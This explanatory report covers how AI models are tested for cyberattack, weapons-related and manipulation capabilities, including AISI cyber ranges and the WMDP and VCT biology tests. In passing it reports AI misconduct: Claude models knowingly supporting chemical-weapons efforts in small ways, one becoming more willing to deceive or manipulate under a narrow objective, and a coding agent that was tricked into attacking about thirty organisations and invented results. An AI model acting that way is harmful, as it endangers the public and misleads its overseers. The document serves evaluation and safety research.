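# Testing AI models for cyberattack capability, help with weapons of mass destruction, and manipulation or deception of people

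## What did Anthropic ask to have tested, and what makes a good test?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause serious harm. Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and large-scale manipulation or deception get the most attention. AI companies, government institutes and independent organisations run these tests on new models, and the results affect whether a company releases a model and how closely it guards it.

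On 1 July 2024 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, offered to pay outsiders to build more of these tests. In the announcement, *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations*, it wrote that demand for good safety tests was "outpacing the supply". Anthropic's *Charting a path to AI accountability*, which describes an earlier submission to a US government agency, had already recommended more funding for evaluation research.

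For cybersecurity, Anthropic wanted to know whether a model could assist in operations at the level of an "advanced persistent threat" actor, or run them alone. Such an actor is a well-resourced group, often working for a state, that can stay inside a network for months. Anthropic singled out finding weaknesses in software, writing code that exploits them, and moving from one compromised machine to others on the same network. It suggested new capture-the-flag challenges as one test format. These are security puzzles in which the solver breaks into a practice system and retrieves a hidden string. Anthropic wrote that existing tests were often too simple or had solutions available online.

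On chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, Anthropic asked for tests of whether a model could make a person, expert or not, significantly better at creating such a threat, and whether it could design new threats worse than the known ones. Applicants had to show that their test targeted the steps that actually hold people back. On social manipulation, Anthropic asked how far models might amplify "disinformation and manipulation", while conceding that nobody yet had a solid theory of how this ability raises real-world risk. The remaining categories were model autonomy (whether a model can do AI research, acquire money and computing power, or copy itself elsewhere), other national security risks, and misalignment, meaning models that pursue dangerous goals of their own and deceive people about it.

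The post doesn't mention deepfakes (fabricated images, recordings and videos), though people often associate them with this part of the call. Two trade reports from that week, by SiliconANGLE and BigDATAwire, don't mention them either. The example probably came from other press coverage, but this is unconfirmed.

### Benchmarks, baselines, uplift and threat models

A harmless example helps explain the vocabulary. Suppose a village bakery fears it will lose business because AI models will teach its customers to make their own sourdough, so it decides to test the models.

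The cheapest test the bakery can write is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks scored the same way for every model. It might write 500 multiple-choice questions on flour, yeast and oven temperatures and count the right answers. Real benchmarks often look like this. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* describes one of the best known, the Massive Multitask Language Understanding benchmark, as about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects. In early 2024 Anthropic reported that its model Claude 3 Opus scored 86.8% on it, against 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. Chance alone could produce a gap that small, and the article urges readers to be sceptical of how companies present such numbers.

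The baker learns little from a model's score of 80% without a baseline, a performance to compare it with. If professional bakers score 85% and random guessing gives 25%, 80% is impressive. But if most of his customers also score 80%, the model adds nothing to what they can already do.

Uplift is how much better a person does with the model than with other tools already available. An uplift trial measures it directly. The bakery recruits beginners, randomly assigns them to two groups, gives one group a model and the other only a search engine, and judges the loaves. If 20% of the search group and 25% of the model group produce a decent loaf, the uplift is five percentage points. A difference that small is hard to distinguish from luck. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard, the bakery would need roughly 1,100 people in each group. This helps explain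 why Anthropic said it wanted to run regular trials with thousands of participants. It also asked for help finding people motivated enough to finish the tasks, because a volunteer who gives up early provides no evidence about the model.

A threat model is an account of who could cause what harm, by what broad steps, and where an AI model would make a difference. The bakery's threat model concerns customers who own an oven and have never baked. They have to find a recipe, keep a starter alive for a week, judge by touch when the dough has risen enough, and bake it. Recipes are in every library, so a model that recites them wouldn't lose the bakery any customers. Beginners fail at judging the dough. If the 500 questions are all about recipes, the bakery will learn nothing about its problem, however carefully it runs the benchmark.

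### What a model can do, tends to do, and lets users obtain

Capability is what a model can do at its best, such as coaching a beginner to bake a good loaf. Propensity is how often a model behaves in a certain way. A model that could coach anyone may still never mention home baking when a customer asks where to buy bread. Safeguards are the trained refusals, filters and monitoring that limit what users can get from a model. If a bakery puts a model in its shop app and blocks questions about dough, the model is still just as capable, and a test of the safeguards would check whether customers can get the advice anyway.

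A test designed for one of these can badly mislead about another. If the bakery ran its questions through the shop app and got only refusals, it might wrongly conclude that the model knows nothing about bread. Testers who want to measure capability therefore try to keep safeguards from interfering. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of a test that Anthropic reported for its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a simulated social media platform on which the model had to run an entire influence operation against moderators and other obstacles. The testers used a version with reduced harmlessness training to measure its raw ability. Google DeepMind (2026) took a related approach to manipulation and explicitly told its model to try to manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour. The results are evidence of what the model can do when instructed, but they don't measure how often it would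 manipulate someone unasked.

Findings about willingness have the opposite gap, since they can leave capability unmeasured. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (February 2026) reported on a risk assessment of two Claude models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. In certain tests where the models operated a computer, Anthropic had found instances of them knowingly supporting, "in small ways", efforts toward chemical weapons. This is worrying as a sign of what a model will go along with, but it is almost no evidence about whether the help would have brought anyone closer to a weapon. Willingness also changes with instructions. When testers told Opus 4.6 to pursue one narrow objective single-mindedly, it seemed more willing to manipulate or deceive other participants.

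These categories overlap slightly, since a trained refusal is both a tendency of the model and a safeguard. The 2024 call covered all of them. The cyber and CBRN items concerned ability, and much of the misalignment item concerned what models do on their own. Under a separate heading, Anthropic asked for tests of whether classifiers, the automatic filters that screen a model's output, could distinguish truly harmful CBRN material from information that also has ordinary uses.

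### The ten principles

The call also listed ten principles of good evaluations, which Anthropic said it had learned through trial and error. Several of them guard against scores that reflect something other than the ability being tested. The test should not be in the model's training data, or the testers may be measuring memory. Experts in the subject should write or review the questions. Formats should go beyond multiple choice to include, for example, tasks where a program either works or fails, answers graded by another model, or trials with human participants. Test-builders should start with one to five questions, run a model on them, and read the transcripts before writing more.

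Anthropic had its own reason to advise reading transcripts. In an October 2023 post on evaluating AI systems, it described running BBQ, a benchmark that measures social bias in a model's answers. Some of its models got a bias score of zero, and the staff were pleased. Then one of the benchmark's developers, who worked at the company, asked whether the models were answering the questions at all. They had scored zero because they weren't answering, and Anthropic called the score "useless".

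Other principles concern whether people can interpret the result. A test should be hard enough to matter. For Anthropic, that meant testing for the abilities listed at the upper levels of its AI Safety Levels (its scale of the precautions that a model's abilities call for) or for human-expert performance. The test should also come with an expert baseline. The bakery's quiz is too easy if every model scores 98%, because the scores then don't distinguish a model that can coach a beginner from one that has only memorized a cookbook.

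Anthropic also wanted tests to run automatically where possible, with little setup, and wanted their makers to document how they built them and where they are likely to go wrong. It recommended common formats such as Inspect, a software framework for running evaluations. Other things being equal, it preferred 1,000 or 10,000 questions to 100, because a longer test gives a more precise score. If a model's true success rate is p and the n questions are independent of one another, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model that gets half the questions right, that is 5 percentage points with 100 questions and 0.5 percentage points with 10,000. With only 100 questions, a tester comparing this year's model with last year's could easily mistake random variation for improvement.

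These principles conflict more than is apparent from the list. Full documentation helps other people check a test, but a published test is likely to end up in the next model's training data. Volume and realism are harder to reconcile. Ten thousand quiz questions about weapons are cheap to run and give a precise score, but answering them is very different from building a weapon. A week-long trial in which beginners attempt practical tasks is closer to the real threat, but it is slow, expensive and statistically weak. Anthropic partly acknowledged this by adding that small, high-quality tests are also valuable.

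The tenth and most demanding principle is that a high score on a safety evaluation should ideally convince experts that a major incident is possible. Anthropic admitted that when models had scored highly, experts had usually decided that a high score on that version of the test was "not sufficient to worry them".

In the bakery example, a score of 90% on the quiz sounds alarming before the test. When a model then gets 90%, the baker remembers that none of his customers ever failed because they lacked facts about yeast. The quiz covered something a home baker needs but left out the thing that stops most of them. Such a test is still useful while scores are low, because a model that cannot answer basic questions is unlikely to be much of a coach (assuming the testers made a proper effort to get its best performance). From a high score, the baker learns only that he can no longer rule the danger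 out.

Experts who decide after seeing a result that it does not worry them may have found a flaw in the test, or they may have raised their threshold for concern. In its admission, Anthropic named no tests and gave no counts, so readers cannot tell which happened. A company that wants to sell its model also has an interest in the milder conclusion. The experts can guard against this by writing down beforehand which score would change their minds, and why. To do that, they must first spell out the threat model, as the principle suggests.

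### Objections to the call

The trade press raised doubts within the week. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches new program to fund creation of more reliable AI benchmarks* (2024) warned that any AI company that sets up benchmarks stands to profit if they show its models beating the others. It added that researchers might have to accept definitions of safety they disagreed with, because Anthropic wanted the tests to fit its own safety levels. BigDATAwire's *Anthropic Looks To Fund Advanced AI Benchmark Development* (2024) noted that Anthropic's claims for its latest model rested on internal tests, and questioned whether Google and OpenAI would accept the new benchmarks as a standard.

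The commercial objection is sound, but the incentive is reversed for tests of dangerous abilities. A company profits from a high score in mathematics or programming. On a test of weapons knowledge it would prefer a low score, because a high one commits it to costly precautions under its own policy. A company-funded test of dangerous abilities is therefore less likely to overstate the model's skill than to be too weak to reveal those abilities, or to leave room to explain away a bad result. The objection about definitions applies to both kinds of test.

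Lin, in *Anthropic to fund the creation of more reliable AI benchmarks*, doubted the impartiality of the funded projects. She also reported that some experts, whom she did not name, thought talk of catastrophic and deceptive AI could distract from more pressing questions of regulation. Anthropic did ask for tests of present harms, including bias, discrimination, over-reliance on AI, emotional attachment and economic effects, and for better coverage of languages other than English. But it listed these after the catastrophic risks, and whether they got a fair share of the money depends on which projects Anthropic funded.

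Little about this is public. The Stack quoted the application page as offering a pilot lasting a few weeks, after which Anthropic would either scale up the project or sign a letter of intent to buy the finished test. Developers could distribute or sell their work to governments, researchers and other laboratories, but The Stack found it unclear how Anthropic meant to share what it acquired. No list of funded tests appears to be public, and no published test seems to credit the programme. Without such a list, outsiders cannot check whether the funded tests were lenient, whether they met the ten principles, or how the money was divided between catastrophic and everyday harms.

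Some funders have no model to sell. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, ran its own call for benchmarks of how well AI agents perform consequential real-world tasks, with expected grants of $0.3 million to $3 million, and has since closed it. But two years after its own call, Anthropic was still paying evaluators itself, and was still uneasy about it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published in September, announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic, and that each firm expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. It also acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what evaluators may see or how they should report it. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) noted that Anthropic thought pooled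 or government money would be better, and that Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A month after the announcement, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) listed independence among the things an evaluator needs, including owning no shares in the company under evaluation. Accenture is a paid contractor and a major customer, so it has closer ties to Anthropic than that ideal suggests.

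METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, comes nearer to it. METR is funded by donations, though AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that six METR staff received access comparable to an employee's in October 2026, with the right to publish their conclusions without a veto from Anthropic. The first results appeared in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI speeds up the company's own research. The evaluators could publish their overall conclusions about risk and disclose that redactions had been made, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster.

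## How is the ability to carry out cyberattacks measured?

An attack on a company's computers usually goes through several stages. The attacker looks for machines exposed to the internet, breaks into one, explores the internal network, and takes over more machines until it reaches the data or controls it wants. Cyber tests differ mainly in how many of these stages they include. A capture-the-flag challenge tests a narrow skill on a puzzle. An exploit benchmark uses flaws in real software. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model has to complete many steps of an attack. Ranges are the most realistic of these tests and the slowest to build and run, so testers often have to draw conclusions from only a dozen or so runs.

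### Capture-the-flag challenges

Capture-the-flag challenges are easy to score because the model either submits the hidden string or doesn't. Its score is the share of challenges it solves. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) lists several public collections, including Cybench, with 40 professional-level challenges, and NYU CTF Bench, with about 200.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, sorts the tasks in its own test suite by the level of human skill they require. In 2024, AISI and its American counterpart tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 36% of the apprentice-level tasks in the UK suite. Siddik, citing AISI, reports that success on apprentice-level tasks rose from roughly 10% to 50% over two years, across more than 30 systems. By spring 2026, the focus had moved to expert-level tasks. gentic.news reported that OpenAI's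 GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of AISI's expert tasks and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 68.6%. That gap is too small to rank the two models reliably on a suite of ordinary size.

The puzzle format helps the solver a good deal, who knows that the system has a weakness, that somebody has already found a way in, and that the hidden string (the flag) will confirm success. A real attacker may spend days on a system that has no usable weakness, and has to decide when to give up. The challenge also ends at a point where a real intrusion would often be just starting. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) object in *AGENTCYBERRANGE* that hunting for a flag does not capture a realistic intrusion.

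Sanabria, who writes for security practitioners, makes almost the opposite criticism in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (2026). He argues that real attacks are much simpler than most of these puzzles, because criminals want easy money rather than a challenge. Both criticisms can be right, since a puzzle can demand more ingenuity than the typical break-in and still leave out most of what a break-in involves.

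Tests of single skills are also becoming saturated, meaning that models score too high for the tests to distinguish between them. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on individual network attack tasks, compared with 94% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On individual tasks in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, GPT-6 Astra also averaged 100%, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

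### Flaws in real software

Most programs contain mistakes, many of which at worst make the program crash. An exploit is code that uses a mistake to gain some control over the machine. Exploit benchmarks test whether a model can write one. They use flaws from real products, so a success is stronger evidence of real-world ability than solving an artificial puzzle.

In each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, the model receives an input that triggers a known flaw and has to turn that input into a working exploit. The flaws are in ordinary programs, in the core of the Linux operating system, and in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. In the best results Siddik lists, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks (17%) and GPT-5.5 on 120 (13%). GPT-6 Astra later reached 42.4%, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on OpenAI's figures by the consultancy noze.

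ExploitBench covers only V8. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it, but noze noted that the model scored 39.0% on a version OpenAI had rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The drop has at least two possible explanations. The model may have learned about the older flaws during training, since researchers often publish detailed analyses of them, and the 100% would then overstate its skill. Or the newer flaws may be harder to exploit because browser makers keep adding protections, which would mean that the skill is real but less effective against current software. The two scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but 39.0% is the more relevant number either way for someone worried about attacks on up-to-date browsers.

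Scores on benchmarks with the same name are not always comparable. MindFort, a security vendor, describes ExploitBench as 20 severe flaws on which the model must achieve "arbitrary code execution", meaning that it can run any code on the target. An official assessment of another model in July 2026 used 41 flaws. That model scored 32% but never achieved arbitrary code execution, so the scoring evidently gave credit for partial progress. Its score therefore can't be compared directly with GPT-6 Astra's 100%.

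Both benchmarks give the model a flaw, so they don't test whether it can find one. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser, and MindFort reported that GPT-6 Astra found and combined two previously unknown flaws in testing before its release. These discoveries show that models can find flaws outside prepared tasks, but they have no success rate because nobody knows how many flaws there were to find.

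### Cyber ranges

Liu and colleagues built AgentCyberRange so that researchers outside governments and AI companies could run this kind of test. One part tests whether a model can break into 15 real web applications with 110 vulnerabilities, some of them previously unknown. The model normally starts with only the application's address. The other part tests what a model can do once it has a way in, using eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines, some with decoys or active defences. A separate program checks for evidence that an attack worked, so the score does not depend on the model's own account.

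Of the six AI systems the researchers tested, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex did best, solving 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks. With hints, it solved 33.0% and 46.3%. The hints for web tasks included the location and type of the weaknesses, and those for network tasks included the network's layout and known flaws. The hints roughly doubled success on the web tasks, so finding the weaknesses was a large part of the difficulty, but the model still failed two-thirds of those tasks even with the hints. These figures predate GPT-6 Astra, and are better evidence of which stages are hard than of how well the best models now perform.

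AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI scores models by how many steps they complete and how often they finish all 32. Weaker models rarely finish, so the step count helps distinguish a model that stops at step 3 from one that stops at step 30.

In March 2026 no public model could complete a simulated company attack of this sort. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites figures published that month by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which show that over 18 months the best public models had gone from almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack. A full attempt cost about £65. In April AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones. According to *Claude Mythos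 Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version succeeded in 6 of 10. The later version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulation of an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

Open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, could spread this ability beyond the few companies able to restrict access to it. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released one called Kimi K3 in July 2026. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested it together, and the results appeared on 23 July in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to Woodward and Rogoyski's summary, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the range once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed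 models did so six or seven times. On ExploitBench it scored 32%, compared with 24% for the previous best open-weight model.

The testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, so Kimi K3 was compared with versions that ordinary customers don't get. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A developer can keep monitoring and filtering a closed model after release, but has much less control over a model that people run on their own machines. Although Kimi K3 was clearly weaker on these tests, the one attack it completed may matter more to an ordinary business than several completed by a closed model, because attackers face fewer barriers to using Kimi K3.

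### Zero Energy

The designers of The Last Ones planted a weak route for the model to find. AISI's next major test, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the test is meant to show whether models can discover and exploit an attack path by themselves in a network "with no intentionally planted route to compromise". AISI built Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. The work took five months.

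The network has separate corporate, management and research sections. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists some of the network's protections, including a dedicated machine for administrators' work, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software on the machines that automatically blocks suspicious activity. Each model started on a machine connected to the network, with no login details or internet access. AISI told it to gain administrative control of the research section and gave no further directions.

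AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated technical fault cut short the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed in every run, though AISI noted that more time, a larger budget or different prompting might have changed the result.

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of model usage, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The median run is more informative, though headlines favoured the fastest. The median was 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Some coverage also compared the five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the range. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026)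 rightly objected that this compares passing a test with building one. The useful comparison would be with a team of human attackers on the same network.

The models' methods of getting in surprised AISI more than their speed. The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior on its earlier ranges. An evaluator would also want to see it before concluding that a model can handle a network whose weaknesses were not planted for it.

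The conditions of the test limit that conclusion considerably:

- AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of forbidden requests in a set of attempts to get around its safeguards, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- Nobody was defending the network. Automatic protections were running, but no security team, human or AI, was watching for an intruder and responding.
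- A mistake in the setup gave the models more access than AISI had intended. They could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI likened this to starting with a foothold inside the network.
- One set of Windows protections was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small, with no real users, cloud services or forgotten old equipment. This could make an attack harder or easier, because there are fewer ways in and also less to find one's way around.

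The mistake in the setup removed much of the first stage of the attack, so the runs mainly tested whether a model can get from inside a network to its best-protected part, which is less than AISI had set out to measure. According to Thesis9, AISI nevertheless said that the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the models' cyber abilities, and in particular the criterion that they can devise and carry out a new attack from start to finish on a hardened target. The evidence for "from start to finish" is weaker than for the rest of that criterion. This should reassure defenders only a little, because attackers can get inside a network in many ways, including through careless employees, and companies are often advised to assume that someone already has. AISI's next version will separately test attacks that start outside the network and attacks that start inside it.

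### What a dozen runs can show

Range tests produce small numbers, as the full completions reported in 2026 show.

| Model | Range | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 or 3 of 10 (reports differ) |
| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
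| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

If the runs are independent, twelve successes in twelve attempts are compatible with a true success rate on this range as low as about 78%, by a one-sided 95% bound. A model with a true success rate of p has a p¹² chance of succeeding every time. That chance is 28% for a true rate of 90% and about 7% for a true rate of 80%, and it falls to 5%, the usual threshold, at a true rate of about 78%. For GPT-6 Astra's 11 out of 11, the bound is about 76%.

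To raise the bound to 95%, AISI would need 59 successes in a row. At the median price that would cost about $10,000 in model usage, which is small next to five months of skilled work. The statistical uncertainty here would be cheap to reduce. It also matters little for judging the danger. An attacker who succeeds 78% of the time, and can try again independently, succeeds at least once in two attempts about 95% of the time. (On a real network a failed first attempt might alert the defenders, and then the second would not be independent.)

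By the same arithmetic, a model that fails all 12 of its runs may still have a true success rate of up to 22%. The improvement from 3 to 6 completions on The Last Ones is also less impressive than it looks. If those nine successes were distributed at random among the 20 runs, the later version would get six or more of them about 18% of the time. Luck is a much less plausible explanation for the gap on Zero Energy between GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every run, and its two successors.

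The larger uncertainty is what share of hardened networks GPT-6.2 Astra could defeat. All 12 runs took place on one network, Zero Energy, with one mistake in its setup. They provide a lot of evidence about how reliably the model defeats that network, but very little about how it would do on others. AISI would need to test it on more networks to reduce this uncertainty, since more runs on Zero Energy would not help.

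### Would it work against a defended network?

AISI accepts that the test does not show whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access, or cause damage on a live network. But it describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools around the model, bigger budgets or a human guiding it could all improve performance. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls the results evidence of "a rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026". AISI did not measure how much the models help a human attacker, which for most threat models is at least as important as what the models can do alone.

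The NCSC drew a more urgent conclusion in its response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), writing that the progress of the best models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

The main sceptical argument predates Zero Energy. Woodward and Rogoyski reviewed the real AI-assisted campaigns known by the summer of 2026 and found that the attackers had used familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords. In their view, AI "scales the exploitation of existing gaps" and does not yet create access where basic security is sound. Zero Energy is evidence against this claim in general, since its designers followed many standard defensive practices and the models still got past them. It is weaker evidence against the claim about gaining access from outside, because the mistake in the setup helped the models get in.

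Tests that include some opposition give the sceptics better evidence. Irregular measured evasion, the skill of avoiding detection, separately from other skills. GPT-6 Astra, which solved Zero Energy in every finished run, scored 52%, almost the same as the 51% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed it every time. Liu and colleagues also found that models entered decoy machines and left signs that a defender could notice, although some altered their attacks to get past automatic defences. If this pattern holds, a competent security team watching Zero Energy would have had 15 hours in a typical run to notice something odd.

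Irregular also reported no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra against "fully hardened targets", while AISI found that the same model took over a network that press reports call hardened. These findings can both be true, because "hardened" has no agreed meaning and the targets were different. AISI's network was missing a few months of updates and one group of protections, and a defender with both might have fared better. Settling the question would require testing the same model on one well-maintained network, with and without a security team on duty. Nobody has published such a test.

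Companies differ greatly in how well they watch their networks. A large bank has staff on duty through the night, while a dental practice may have automatic protections but nobody looking at the alerts. Zero Energy is close to the dental practice, apart from its careful design. The lack of defenders in the range is therefore fairly realistic for organisations of this kind.

### AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026

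Researchers can check these measurements against real intrusions. The first large case became public in November 2025, when Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had tricked the company's coding agent into attacking about 30 organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski put the model's share of the tactical work at 80 to 90%. A few of the attacks succeeded. The model also overstated its findings and invented some results, so the operators had to check its work.

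For much of 2026, the expected surge in attacks did not appear. On 22 September, Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but that attacks had not risen comparably. Several companies' models had reached real systems during tests over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. On 3 November, Martin wrote in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws discovered.

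Three weeks later the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using automated tools, made for authorised security testing, together with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reported that some incidents caused downtime and others gave attackers a foothold for further activity. In December, *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (The Hacker News, 2026) described an intrusion at an internet provider. The attacker, whom Microsoft linked to an AI attack tool, gained access to subscriber records and planted malicious programs on three servers within 13 minutes.

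These attacks have little in common with the original research that AISI saw on Zero Energy. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC found that none of the weaknesses was new, that the agents used tools already available to a typical attacker, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The activity was also noisy and easy to detect. The agency still spoke of an "uplift in capability", because the tools work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little. A test that measures only whether a model can complete the hardest task will miss this kind of uplift, because attackers were getting more done without using more sophisticated methods.

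The difference between the range results and the real attacks probably has more than one cause. Sanabria argues that opportunistic criminals don't need new vulnerabilities while years-old ones still earn them money, though he expects them to adopt AI quickly if it becomes able to run an entire attack. Access also matters, because the models that solved Zero Energy did so without safeguards, whereas many of the attackers were using cheap open models. If easy targets are the main reason, attacks will become more sophisticated as companies fix old weaknesses. If the main reason is access, their sophistication will depend largely on how quickly open-weight models catch up. One of them, Kimi K3, completed The Last Ones about three months after AISI reported the first completion by any model.

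The public record is also biased, because agencies can count only the attacks that somebody notices and so are likely to miss quiet intrusions. The NCSC's observation that AI-driven attacks are noisy is good evidence about the attacks it found, but much weaker evidence about whether stealthier ones are taking place.

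## What do tests of weapons-related knowledge and lab skill show?

Testers can let a model attack a practice network, but they cannot responsibly run the same kind of test with a biological or chemical weapon. Instead, they use questions about related science, problems from ordinary laboratories, and harmless tasks that need some of the same skills. Models now outscore human experts on many of these tests. The results are better evidence of a model's ability to help with weapons when the test is closer to the real work.

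### A multiple-choice exam

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), is a public benchmark of hazardous knowledge. It has 4,157 questions with four options each, on biology, chemistry and computer security. Despite its name, it has no radiological or nuclear questions. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions by starting from threat models and working out what an attacker would need to know. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the set cost more than $200,000 to develop.

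WMDP's questions leave out the most dangerous material because a public exam on weapon-making would itself help attackers. Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels, with textbook science at the bottom and instructions for weapons at the top. They draw the questions from the middle level, which covers knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, is closely related to it, or forms one component of it. They assume that a model that knows the dangerous material will usually know this related material too.

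A low score is more informative than a high one. A model that scores well may still be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The model also only has to pick the right answer from four options, which is easier than producing it without them.

AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that OpenAI's o1 model scored about 87% on WMDP, compared with 60% for human experts. Both scores include some lucky guesses. If a test-taker knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random among four options, the expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. By that formula, o1 knew about 83% of the answers and the experts about 47%, a gap of 36 percentage points rather than 27. But the exam mostly tests theory, so an expert who scored 60% may still be able to run an experiment.

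### The Virology Capabilities Test

Experiments often fail for reasons that textbooks don't cover, and researchers learn to fix them by asking colleagues. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* describes the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a research group, wrote to measure this kind of troubleshooting. For each question, test-takers read a description of an experiment, often with a picture, and say what went wrong or what to do next.

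According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists with an average of nearly six years of research experience contributed more than 500 questions for the test from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who had written them. The organisers then dropped any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left 322.

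The researchers also tried to be fair to the human experts by giving each virologist only questions that matched their declared specialities and letting them use the internet. The virologists scored 22.1% on average. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to outscore the median virologist. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, ran 27 models on eight biology tests and found that the best score on VCT's text-only questions more than quadrupled between late 2022 and April 2025.

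Scores have kept rising. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published on 2 December, OpenAI's newest flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored about 61%, roughly three points higher than GPT-6 Astra and well above the expert baseline of 21.6%. OpenAI had switched off the system's biology filters, and the score excludes questions the model refused, so it reflects the model's ability rather than the help ordinary users can get. The model also scored about 61% on VCT-v2, which SecureBio updated to resist shortcuts, so shortcuts probably explain little of the original score. On SecureBio's other knowledge tests, GPT-6.2 Astra improved slightly on one and did worse on two, and SecureBio saw no "distinct step change" in its biological abilities.

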